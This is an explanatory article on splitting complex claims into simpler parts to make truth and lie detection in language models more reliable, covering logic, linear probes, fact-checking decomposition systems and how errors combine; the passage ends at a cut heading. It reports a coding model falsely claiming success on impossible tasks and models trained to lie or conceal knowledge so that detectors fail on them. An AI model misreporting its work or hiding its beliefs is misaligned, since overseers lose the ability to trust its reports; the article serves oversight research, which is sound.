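# Splitting complex claims into simpler parts to make truth detection in language models more reliable

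## What truth detectors do and why one might split a claim

A truth detector takes a statement and returns a verdict, or a probability, on whether the statement is true or whether a language model takes it to be true. Researchers build truth detectors because language models write more than people can check, and some of what they write is false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure for impossible coding tasks, on which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The overseer is the person or system that must decide whether to trust such a report.

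Suppose a coding agent hands in its work with this message: "I fixed the memory leak, and the one test that still fails either failed before my change or fails because the test server is down." An overseer who wants a single verdict on that sentence has a lot to investigate at once. Split up, the message contains three claims:

- A: the agent fixed the memory leak.
- B: the remaining test failed before the agent's change.
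- C: the remaining test fails because the test server is down.

The message is true if A is true and at least one of B and C is true. The overseer can check B in minutes by running the old version of the code, and can check C by looking at the server. Only A takes much work to check, because a leak may show up only after hours of running.

The complex claim is the whole, and A, B and C are its parts. A detector can judge the whole at once, which gives a direct verdict, or judge the parts and derive a combined verdict from them. A claim that is not split further is called atomic. Where to stop splitting is a choice, since A could be split again into "there was a leak", "the leak is gone" and "the agent's change removed it".

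The rules for combining the verdicts on the parts come from elementary logic. "A and B" is a conjunction, and A and B are its conjuncts. "A or B" is a disjunction, and A and B are its disjuncts. "Not A" is the negation of A.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B (inclusive) | A or B but not both (exclusive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
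| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | false |

A conjunction is false if any conjunct is false, so the overseer can stop checking if the leak is still there. A disjunction is true if at least one disjunct is true. The inclusive and exclusive readings of "or" differ only in the top row, where both parts are true. If the test failed before the change and the server is also down, the agent's message is true on the inclusive reading and false on the exclusive one. "Disjunction" without a qualifier means the inclusive reading, but everyday English uses both ("soup or salad" on a menu normally means one of them). A detector may therefore judge both parts of an "or" claim correctly and still get the whole claim wrong because it misinterprets "or".

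### Truth and what the model takes to be true

A model can produce a false statement because its beliefs are wrong, or because the statement contradicts beliefs that are right. Checking the statement against the facts should expose both kinds of error, but checking it against the model's beliefs should expose only the second.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false. The definition does not require an intent to deceive, so a model lies if it answers "Toronto" when a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France. A model that named Toronto in every context would be making an honest error, which could not be detected with access to the model alone. They focus on lies in this sense because, when a model knows more than any human, an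 overseer may only be able to check its statements against the model's own beliefs.

Belief needs an operational definition before anyone can measure it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define it as what the model consistently asserts as a plain helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions where the assistant disagreed with the facts. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but the truth and the model's default belief coincide on every remaining question, so a detector's score cannot show whether the detector tracks truth or belief.

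In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) interpret their results as evidence that role-play can change what a model says with little change in what it represents as true. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in the voice of historical figures, after which the model presented itself as the character in 98% of identity checks. They also measured the model's internal states on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. False claims that people of the character's era believed moved up that scale by only 0.05. The authors concede, however, that their instrument may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text.

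### Three kinds of detector

In the simplest form of detection, the overseer quotes a statement back to the model and asks whether it contains a falsehood. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a less direct method, which puts a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions to a model after a suspected lie and feeds the answers to a small statistical classifier. The classifier, trained on GPT-3.5 lying about factual questions, also worked on other models and on lies in settings such as sales. The overseer doesn't need access to the model's internals or the right answer to the original question. In another variant, a second model judges the transcript, including any written reasoning. An obvious worry is that all of these methods depend on text from the model under suspicion.

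A probe works on the model's internal activations instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one), and these numbers are the activations. Researchers record them for statements whose truth they know, then fit a small classifier to predict the label. A linear probe computes

s = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. The higher the score s, the more the probe leans towards "true". Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting the weights, also converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and if true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements for this and read the activations at each statement's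 last token.

Probes take little compute. According to Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) in *The Geometry of Lies*, a probe needs one such multiplication per response and no extra run of the model. A probe might also catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. But fitting a probe favors any property that goes along with truth in the training statements, even if that property is unrelated to truth elsewhere.

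A third kind of detector checks the statement against outside evidence, such as documents, measurements, or a rerun of the test. It assesses whether the statement is true but doesn't show what the model believes. Much of the work on splitting claims comes from automated fact-checking, which uses this kind of detector. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) had annotators write the yes-or-no questions that mattered to the verdict on each of 1,200 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One was a Facebook post claiming that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden ordered all federal vehicles to go electric. The annotator asked whether she bought the stock that day, whether the order covered all federal vehicles, and whether this was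 improper insider trading. In the summary, the fact-checker answered no to the insider-trading question and did not settle the other two. Chen and colleagues point out that a label such as "half-true" on its own leaves the reader guessing which part of a claim failed.

### How well detectors work

Accuracy is the share of statements that a detector classifies correctly. It can mislead when true and false statements are unequal in number, and compound claims tend to make them unequal. If A and B are each true half the time, independently, "A and B" is true only a quarter of the time, so a detector that labels every such claim false scores 75%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of true statements accepted and the share of false statements rejected, so the same detector scores only 50%.

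AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly drawn true statement a higher score than a randomly drawn false one, so it needs no cutoff between "true" and "false". A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one. In lie detection, the same measure compares honest answers with lies.

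By these measures, the field has improved from a modest base. Wang and colleagues tested five settings in which Claude models lie, three of which used models trained to lie. Simply asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and their best method raised that to 0.88. They dropped linear probes, which did poorly in early trials. They had more success making models honest. Fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompting raised it to 65%.

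The most discouraging results come from models trained to hide something. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, first tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour or a piece of knowledge, such as that the user is a woman, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the relevant belief. The three detectors that rely on activations or answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies but 0.50–0.65 on the trained models. One probe kept an AUROC of 0.75 while its balanced accuracy dropped to 0.52, because it still ranked many lies correctly but its cutoff no longer separated lies from honest answers well. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly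 because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there. They conclude that detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but that high-confidence claims about what a model believes are well out of reach.

Von Klinski and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In one of their tests, a model is told to answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is given in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested scored between 0.03 and 0.39 AUROC, below the chance level of 0.5, and the exception scored below chance on other tests. The low-scoring probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer follows the instruction. Their own probe, whose training data include cases where the instruction demands a wrong answer, scored perfectly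 on this test and 0.976 on true and false answers given under the same role-play prompt. The researchers expect that other confounders remain.

Detectors perform worse when the cutoff is strict. Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to each flag 1% of honest answers, roughly the false-alarm rate that might be acceptable when monitoring heavy traffic. At that setting, no detector caught even half of the lies on any model.

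### The proposal

All the detectors in these evaluations return one score for a whole response. The proposal to split claims builds on the idea that almost any complex sentence can be broken into simpler ones joined by "and" or "or". For example, "This is a red apple" becomes "This is an apple" and "This is red". The overseer runs a detector on each part, then combines the verdicts or compares them with the direct verdict on the whole. There are three separate hopes for this method. One can fail while the others hold, but all three assume that the recombined parts mean the same as the original sentence.

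The simplest reason to split a claim is the hope that its parts are easier to judge than the whole, as with the coding agent's message. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the same idea for overseeing AI research, where a task that people judge badly might be broken into subtasks that they judge better. They doubt that existing schemes, including debate between models, will achieve this, because none has a good way to recombine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. Evidence from fact-checking is mixed. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports large gains from splitting when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable label, and small gains or losses otherwise. Sometimes the problem with a claim is not in any single part. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, every statistic that Biden quoted was correct, but fact-checkers rated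 the claim half-true because the figures covered different periods and were not comparable.

Another hope is that disagreement between the verdicts on a claim and on its parts will reveal errors. If a detector accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B", at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, and the overseer can tell this without knowing whether A or B is true. Four of the eight possible patterns of verdicts on A, B and "A and B" are logically inconsistent. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct. A detector that tracked the beliefs of a consistent flat-earther would give consistent verdicts on claims joined by "and" or "or", but it would still be wrong about the shape of the Earth. Similarly, a model's probabilities for related claims can be coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability, without being accurate.

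The last reason to split claims is that it might help train a probe, though only where the overseer has access to the model's activations. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe without truth labels by requiring it to assign opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Features unrelated to truth can also satisfy this requirement, so CCS may find one of those instead. Conjunctions and disjunctions add further requirements, since the truth value the probe assigns to "A and B" should follow from the values it assigns to A and to B. Enough of these requirements might rule out some of the irrelevant features. They would not rule out a feature that tracks the flat-earther's beliefs, because those beliefs satisfy all of them.

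## How a claim is split, and what the parts can lose

Splitting a complex sentence into simpler ones works best when the sentence is a list of facts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". This splits into four claims: Babbage was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. The sentence is the conjunction of these four, so the split loses nothing. It also shows where the error is, since Babbage was English.

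"This is a red apple" also splits well, into "this is red" and "this is an apple". "This is a small elephant" splits less well, because "this is small" is false of any elephant unless the listener knows to compare it with other elephants. "This is a fake gun" cannot be split this way at all, because a fake gun is not a gun. All three phrases put an adjective before a noun, so a program that uses only grammar will split them in the same way.

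### Sentences that "and" and "or" cannot rebuild

"And" and "or" are truth-functional, which means that the truth values of the parts determine the truth value of the whole. Many other connecting words are not. A word is not truth-functional if each part can have the same truth value in two situations while the whole is true in one and false in the other.

"Because" fails this test. In the coding agent's message, claim C was that the remaining test fails because the test server is down. Even if the test does fail and the server is down, C is false if a typo in the test causes the failure. An overseer who finds the server down has therefore not yet confirmed C. The causal link has to be a separate part, and judging it may be about as hard as judging C.

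"The agent ran the tests and committed the code" normally means that the tests came first. Logical "and" ignores order, so both parts would also be true of an agent that committed untested code and ran the tests afterwards. This is easy to fix by adding a third part, "the tests ran before the commit".

Comparisons, reports and conditionals cause similar trouble:

- "Anna is taller than Ben" can be true of two tall people or two short ones, so "Anna is tall" is not one of its parts.
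- "The minister said that unemployment fell" is true if she said it, whatever happened to unemployment.
- Logic textbooks offer a truth-functional reading of "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". On that reading, "if this glass falls, it will turn into a bird" is true of every glass that never falls, which is not what anyone means by it.

"All" and "some" are easier to handle. Over a complete list of things a₁, …, aₙ, they act as a long conjunction and a long disjunction:

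all are F = F(a₁) and F(a₂) and … and F(aₙ)

some are F = F(a₁) or F(a₂) or … or F(aₙ)

One server that is down refutes "all the servers are up", and one running server proves "some server is up". A claim about all even numbers can't be split into a complete list of claims about each number, but it may still split in another way. *CCS on compound sentences*, a LessWrong forum post, gives the example "Even numbers are divisible by two and are not divisible by three", which splits into "even numbers are divisible by two" and "even numbers are not divisible by three". The split is valid because "all are F and G" is equivalent to "all are F, and all are G". The second part is false because six is divisible by three, so the whole claim is false too. The same kind of split fails with "or". Every whole number is even or odd, but "every whole number is even" and "every whole number is odd" are both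 false.

It also fails when "some" meets "and", and this case is common because sentences about actions contain a hidden "some". On an analysis that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, "Mia flew to Paris on Monday with Ben" means that there was some event e with several properties at once:

∃e (e was a flight by Mia to Paris, and e was on Monday, and e was with Ben)

The obvious split of "Mia flew to Paris on Monday with Ben" into "Mia flew to Paris on Monday" and "Mia flew to Paris with Ben" loses the information that both parts concern the same flight. Each part requires only that some such flight took place, so both are true if Mia flew alone on Monday and with Ben in June.

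### A splitting procedure, step by step

Most current systems use a language model to split claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim, checks the result and repairs it.

In the first step, the CREDENCE prompt tells the model to write simple declarative sentences that keep every name, date and number and add nothing. It tells the model to split "A and B", "A but B", "A so B" and "A because B" into two separate claims, A and B, and to keep reporting verbs, such as "said" in "the minister said". The prompt has no rule for "or" or "if".

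The rule for "because" removes the causal link between the two parts. Tran and colleagues split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into a claim about the database and a claim about the website. They point out that the second claim no longer includes a time. It no longer includes a cause either, yet the split gets perfect scores on their measures of atomicity and of preserved names and numbers.

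The next step is to make each part understandable on its own. Another of their examples is the claim that Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the physics Nobel in 1921. The model's second part begins with "He". A fact-checker who sees only that part can't tell who "He" is, so the system replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name.

Some parts need splitting again. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a Microsoft Research system for checking model-written text against its sources, puts every part back in a queue to be split again. A part is final when the model returns it as a single piece. The program skips parts it has already processed and allows at most 20 attempts. For example, "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" is split into the claim that the company acquired two startups in 2020 and the claim that these acquisitions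 were part of its expansion into healthcare. This split keeps the link between the facts, but the second part makes no sense without the first. That does little harm in VeriTrail because it uses the parts only as context while looking for evidence, then gives its verdict on the whole claim.

The last step is to check the parts. CREDENCE uses a grammatical parser to find parts that are still compound, checks that every name, date and number from the original claim appears in at least one part, and looks for near-duplicates. Fixed rules then split compound parts, restore missing details and delete duplicates. If problems remain, the model can try once to repair its output.

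The rule-based repair is guaranteed to finish if the parser is perfect. If the first output contains k places to split and d pairs of duplicates, each pass removes at least one and creates none, so the repair ends after at most k + d passes. Tran and colleagues give no such guarantee for the model's self-repair, which made the output less atomic in about 4% of calls on one test set. In one case, the model correctly separated two facts about a vaccine, then rejoined them as "The vaccine, which was tested on 3,200 volunteers, reduced symptoms by 35%".

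On 100 sentences in the style of social media, the full procedure raised the share of outputs that passed all three checks from 45% to 88% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. But the researchers had built those sentences with the same splitting logic as the repair rules. On 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the rules left the share of compound parts at 6.6%, and the full procedure lowered it only to 5.3%.

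These checks concern a claim's wording, but a fact-checker may need to cover more. To build the ClaimDecomp dataset, Chen and colleagues had annotators write questions based on the professional fact-checker's written justification for each verdict. The dataset has about two literal questions per claim, which follow from its wording, and one implied question. A model fine-tuned on the data and given only the claim produced 74% of the literal questions but 18% of the implied ones. When it was also given the justification, the figures rose to 95% and 50%. Most implied questions depended on background knowledge, such as whether stock markets react to elections.

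The question about insider trading in the Pelosi example is implied. The Facebook post could have been right about the purchase, the date and the order even if the trade was legal. An implied question therefore goes beyond what the sentence commits its author to, although the fact-checker's verdict may depend on it.

### A worked example with "or"

Consider the claim "Donald Trump, who first took office in 2017, had never held public office or served in the military, but every president before him had done one or the other." A first pass gives three parts:

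- Donald Trump first took office in 2017.
- He had never held public office or served in the military.
- Every president before him had done one or the other.

Replacing "he" and "him" with Trump's name is simple, but the parts also need a time reference. "Donald Trump has never held public office" is false, because the presidency is a public office. The third part is trivially true without the words "before becoming president", because every president has held public office by being president. A check for names and dates would miss the omission, since "Donald Trump" and "2017" both still appear in the first part.

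On the second pass, the "or" in the second part turns out to be an "and". "Not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A, and not B", so the part splits into two conjuncts:

- Before becoming president, Trump had never held public office.
- Before becoming president, Trump had never served in the military.

The third part contains a disjunction inside an "every". "Every earlier president had held public office" is false because Zachary Taylor had been a general but had held no public office. "Every earlier president had served in the military" is false because Herbert Hoover had been secretary of commerce but had not served. The original claim is still true. A valid split has one disjunction for each of the 43 men who were president before Trump, such as "before becoming president, Taylor had held public office or served in the military". The overseer can then split each disjunction in two and stop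 once one half proves true. The split also needs a part stating that the list of 43 is complete.

Most systems have no way to express "or" between parts. They return a flat list and treat the items as joined by "and". Listing A and B separately therefore turns "A or B" into the stronger claim "A and B". It is safer to leave an "or" claim whole, but then the overseer gets none of the benefit of splitting.

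### How parts go wrong

Parts short enough to check easily often lack the context that gave them their meaning. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with an invented biography in which the filmmaker Quentin Tarantino was born in 1902. The sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema" splits into three parts: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. The first and third are true of the real Tarantino, so the false sentence scores 67%.

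Adding the context back makes a single error count three times, because all three parts are false once they mention the 1930s. If the system instead adds context to the sentence before splitting it, it produces the extra part "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", which is true and can inflate the score by recurring for every sentence in the biography.

The added context can also be wrong. In another example, a true statement about the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera became false when the model added the name of a different wrestler. To solve this, the researchers show the verifier both the bare part and the version with context, but ask for a verdict on the bare part only.

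Splitting a claim can introduce a presupposition, something that a sentence or question takes for granted. "Has the agent stopped deleting logs?" takes for granted that it used to delete them, whether the answer is yes or no. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) use the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. A model might turn this into "Which Bollywood movie won the 1928 Oscar?", which presupposes that a Bollywood movie won and that there were Oscars that year, though the first ceremony was in 1929. Their method rewrites the question as a chain: was there an Oscar in 1928, if so did a Bollywood movie win it, and if so which one?

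The chain makes the hidden assumption explicit, but its later questions depend on the earlier answers, so an overseer can't assign them to separate checkers. The chain may also miss parts of a claim. When Roy Dipta and Ferraro compared their questions with an existing set of parts for claims from Wikipedia, a language model judged that the questions covered 87–89% of the parts.

Researchers also haven't agreed on when to stop splitting. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) say the definition of an atomic claim has long been disputed. Drawing on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, they define it as a claim that describes an indivisible minimal fact, which is either a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. They add that it should keep enough information to avoid ambiguity, be worth verifying, and make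 sense without its context. These requirements conflict, as the Tarantino example shows, because the words that let a part stand alone are often further claims.

Systems differ in how finely they split claims. CREDENCE's checker deliberately ignores pairs of nouns such as "Paris and Berlin", so it would accept "Paris and Berlin are capitals" as atomic. By Russell's standard, that sentence contains two claims, one about each city. ("Paris and Berlin are far apart" describes one relationship and does not split.) Wanner, Ebner and colleagues would divide even a date of death into month, day and year, which none of the automatic methods they tested did.

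People don't fully agree on how to split a claim either. When two of Chen and colleagues' annotators worked on the same claim, an average of 18% of their questions had no counterpart in the other's set. Models also have trouble matching human splits. Zhang and colleagues had annotators split 500 long Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 350 of the answers. The model's F1 score was 41% for word-for-word matches and 66% for close matches in meaning. F1 combines how many of the model's claims were right with how many of the annotators' claims it found.

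### The same text with different scores

Wanner and colleagues tested how much the choice of splitting method affects FActScore, a widely used metric that splits a text into parts and reports the percentage that a reference source supports. They took 500 biographies from each of 12 language models, kept the text and the fact-checking procedure the same, and varied only how they split the sentences. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

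| Splitting method | Parts per biography | Parts that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Model given a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Model with the FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Same examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Grammar rules, with a model to tidy the wording | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
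| Model with examples based on Russell and Davidson | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The grammar rules did worst. For example, they turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and such parts counted against the model that had written the biography. GPT-4's biographies ranked first under every other method but third under the grammar rules, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

The methods that relied on a prompted model scored within 2.3 points of each other, which is somewhat reassuring. But methods can split claims very differently and still score the same, as the ones that produced the fewest and the most parts both scored 33.0%. The examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the instruction, since the two methods that used the same examples produced nearly the same number of parts and had nearly the same score.

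Decisions about context have a larger effect. In the *DNDSCORE* experiments, which used the same biographies, the average score was 33.0% when the verifier saw the parts without added context, 46.0% when the system added context to each part after splitting, and 61.5% when the system added context before splitting and also showed the verifier the expanded sentence. A statement such as "61% of this text is accurate" therefore means little without a description of how the text was split and checked.

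### Two conditions for a faithful split

One claim entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. For a whole W and conjuncts P₁, …, Pₙ, a faithful split has to meet two conditions:

1. W entails each of P₁, …, Pₙ.
2. P₁, …, Pₙ together entail W.

The first condition lets the overseer reject the whole if any part is false. Splitting "this is a fake gun" into "this is a gun" and "this is fake" violates this condition, and so do most implied questions. The second condition lets the overseer accept the whole if every part is true, and it fails whenever a split drops a "because". For a disjunction, each disjunct has to entail W instead, and W has to entail "P₁ or … or Pₙ".

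Wanner, Ebner and colleagues recommend a filter that roughly enforces the first condition by removing any part that a language model judges unsupported by the original sentence. With the filter, scores rose under every splitting method, but the methods that relied on a prompted model were still 2.4 points apart. The filter does not help with the second condition because it cannot restore anything the split left out. CREDENCE's check for missing names and numbers addresses that condition only in part, as the database example shows. An unsplit claim meets both conditions, so the conditions can rule out a bad split but cannot determine how finely to split a claim.

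## How errors add up when verdicts on the parts are combined

Even if a claim is split faithfully, the overseer may get wrong verdicts on some of its parts. How much a wrong verdict matters depends on the number of parts and on whether "and" or "or" joins them.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Under the truth-table rules for yes-or-no verdicts, the detector accepts an "and" claim only if it accepts every part, and an "or" claim if it accepts at least one. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that works this way. A language model returns the parts and a logical formula connecting them, and a program evaluates the formula. An "uncertain" verdict on one part may make the whole claim uncertain, depending on the formula, but an "and" claim with a false part is false even if another part is uncertain. If the program can't read the formula, it takes a majority vote over the parts,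 which is a poor substitute because it would accept an "and" claim with three true parts and two false ones.

Probabilities are harder to combine, because P(A) and P(B) alone don't determine the probability of "A and B". Suppose P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.8. "A and B" can't be more probable than B, so its probability is at most 0.8. A is false with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.2, so the probability that at least one is false is no more than 0.3. "A and B" therefore has a probability of at least 0.7. By similar reasoning, "A or B" lies between 0.9 and 1. In general:

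max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

These are the Fréchet bounds, the tightest possible without further information. The probability of "A and B" reaches its maximum of 0.8 if A is true whenever B is, and its minimum of 0.7 if A and B are never false together.

If A and B are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the other, the product rule gives an exact answer:

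P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 0.72

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) = 0.98

The parts of a claim are often not independent. Let A be "the leak is gone" and B be "the agent's change removed the leak". B can't be true unless A is, so "A and B" has the same probability as B, 0.8, and the product rule is too low. The chain rule avoids the problem by using a conditional probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

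Here P(B given A) is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives the correct 0.8. With more parts, each new factor is the probability of the next part given all the earlier ones. The chain rule always holds, but each later question includes more assumptions, which undoes some of the simplification that splitting was meant to provide.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses the product rule to estimate the probability that an AI agent has completed its task. A language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient. For a bug fix, the parts might be that the bug is gone and that the agent introduced no new defects. A model then assigns each part a probability based on evidence from the agent's log, and a program multiplies the probabilities. On three benchmarks, the product was better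 calibrated (closer to the actual success rates) than a model's direct estimate for the whole claim.

This doesn't show that the parts were independent. King and colleagues treat independence as a simplifying approximation. Direct estimates tend to be overconfident, and multiplying probabilities lowers the result. If the parts tend to be true together, the product is too low, which may partly offset the model's overconfidence about each part.

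### How errors accumulate

Whether a detector's errors on A and B are independent depends on the detector, while whether A and B themselves are independent depends on the world. Whether the errors are independent matters even for yes-or-no verdicts.

Take a claim with five conjuncts and a detector that is right 95% of the time on each part, whether the part is true or false, with independent errors. A wholly true claim passes only if the detector is right about all five parts:

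0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The detector errs on 5% of the parts but rejects 23% of the true claims. If exactly one part is false, the claim passes only if the detector wrongly accepts that part and rightly accepts the other four:

0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.04

The combined verdict therefore catches 96% of such claims. This is slightly more than 95% because the detector sometimes misses the false part but wrongly rejects a true one. The overseer then correctly rejects the claim but is mistaken about which part is false.

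| Number of conjuncts | Wholly true claims accepted | Claims with one false part rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | 98% |

The last column rises only because longer claims give the detector more chances to reject a true part by mistake. With 33 parts, about as many as the FActScore prompt produced per biography, a completely true text would pass only 18% of the time.

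When an "or" claim has five disjuncts that are all false, the detector has to reject every one of them to reject the claim, so it wrongly accepts the claim 23% of the time. If exactly one disjunct is true, it wrongly rejects the claim 4% of the time. Splitting therefore tends to produce wrongful rejections of "and" claims and wrongful acceptances of "or" claims. An overseer mainly worried about trusting false claims should be more wary of long "or" claims.

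*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions with compound answers. An "or" answer could still be judged correctly when some verdicts on its parts were wrong, but a single error could make the verdict on an "and" or "neither" answer wrong. "Neither" belongs with "and" because an "or" claim tolerates errors in its parts only when it is true. "Neither A nor B" is correct only when "A or B" is false, so wrongly accepting either part makes the combined verdict wrong.

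### When splitting beats a direct verdict

Suppose a direct detector accepts 85% of true five-part claims. If e is the error rate per part, the combined verdict matches it when

(1 − e)⁵ ≥ 0.85, which means e ≤ 1 − 0.85^(1/5) ≈ 0.032

The detector's error rate can therefore be at most about 3.2% per part. For ten parts the limit is 1.6%, and for twenty it is 0.8%. Dividing the direct detector's error rate by the number of parts gives a quick approximation, here 15%/5 = 3%. Splitting helps only if the error rate on each part is lower than on the whole claim by a factor roughly equal to the number of parts.

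This condition covers only true claims. Suppose the direct detector also rejects 85% of false claims, and each false claim has exactly one false part. At an error rate of 3.2% per part, the combined verdict rejects about 97% of false claims and accepts as many true ones as the direct detector does. At 5%, it accepts fewer true claims (77% instead of 85%) but rejects more false ones (96% instead of 85%). It is then more accurate overall only if fewer than about 59% of the claims are true.

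Even that gain may not be real, because an overseer can also make a direct detector that returns a probability reject more false claims by raising its cutoff. A fair comparison holds one of the two rates equal for both methods and compares the other.

The overseer can adjust the cutoff for the parts too. Let s be the share of true parts that the detector accepts and f the share of false parts that it accepts. A claim with k conjuncts, j of them false, passes with probability

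s^(k−j) × f^j

Whether a wholly true claim is accepted depends only on s. A lenient detector with s = 0.99 and f = 0.15 would accept 95% of true five-part claims and reject 86% of five-part claims with one false part. Both rates are better than the direct detector's, even though the lenient detector wrongly accepts 15% of false parts. For "or" claims, the overseer would want a strict detector instead, because the errors that accumulate are wrongly accepted parts.

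The high share of true parts in real claims also favors leniency. In the dataset behind *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, 20.3% of the claims were false, but only 8.3% of the parts were.

### Correlated errors

Errors on the parts may have a common cause, such as a misleading document or a gap in the model's knowledge. Without independence, the chance of getting every part right has only a range. *Odds Law* (2026) gives it for k steps that must all succeed, where ρᵢ is the reliability of step i:

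1 − Σ(1 − ρᵢ) ≤ overall reliability ≤ the smallest ρᵢ

If the detector accepts each of five true parts 95% of the time, it accepts between 75% and 95% of true conjunctions, depending on how much its errors overlap. If the errors are independent, it accepts 77%, which is near the bottom of the range. If they always occur together on the same claims, it accepts 95%.

Correlated errors do more harm when a claim has several false parts. With independent errors, a five-part claim with two false parts passes 0.2% of the time, since the detector has to miss both. If the detector tends to miss both together, the claim can pass up to 5% of the time. Correlated errors also make the detector more likely to reject an "or" claim with two true disjuncts, since it is more likely to misjudge both.

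In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured such correlations between AI agents over 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, scoring the results with fixed rules. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small 24B, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. With that much overlap, two agents that each failed 10% of the time would both fail about 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the correlation, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no further significant difference.

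Correlations also appear when several models judge the same item:

- In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), two claim verifiers were both wrong on 66 claims, where independence predicted about 22.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model judges carried as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.
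- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth, even though its panel covered seven model families.

Even a modest correlation can produce this effect. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, by a standard formula. With ρ = 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

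These experiments don't measure how a detector's errors correlate across the parts of a claim, which must be known to calculate how often it judges every part correctly. An overseer with labeled examples could measure this correlation directly. Without it, the overseer has only a lower bound on how often every part is judged correctly, and that bound quickly becomes useless as parts are added. If the detector is 95% accurate on each part, the bound reaches zero at twenty parts.

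Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a compromise for agent pipelines, which is to measure how often the stages succeed together and then compute the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements. For a four-stage pipeline, using fourteen such statistics rather than ten raised the guaranteed minimum from 0.25 to 0.41. They advise against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence between stages because, if the model is wrong, more data only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong answer.

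### Why each part can pass a cutoff that the whole fails

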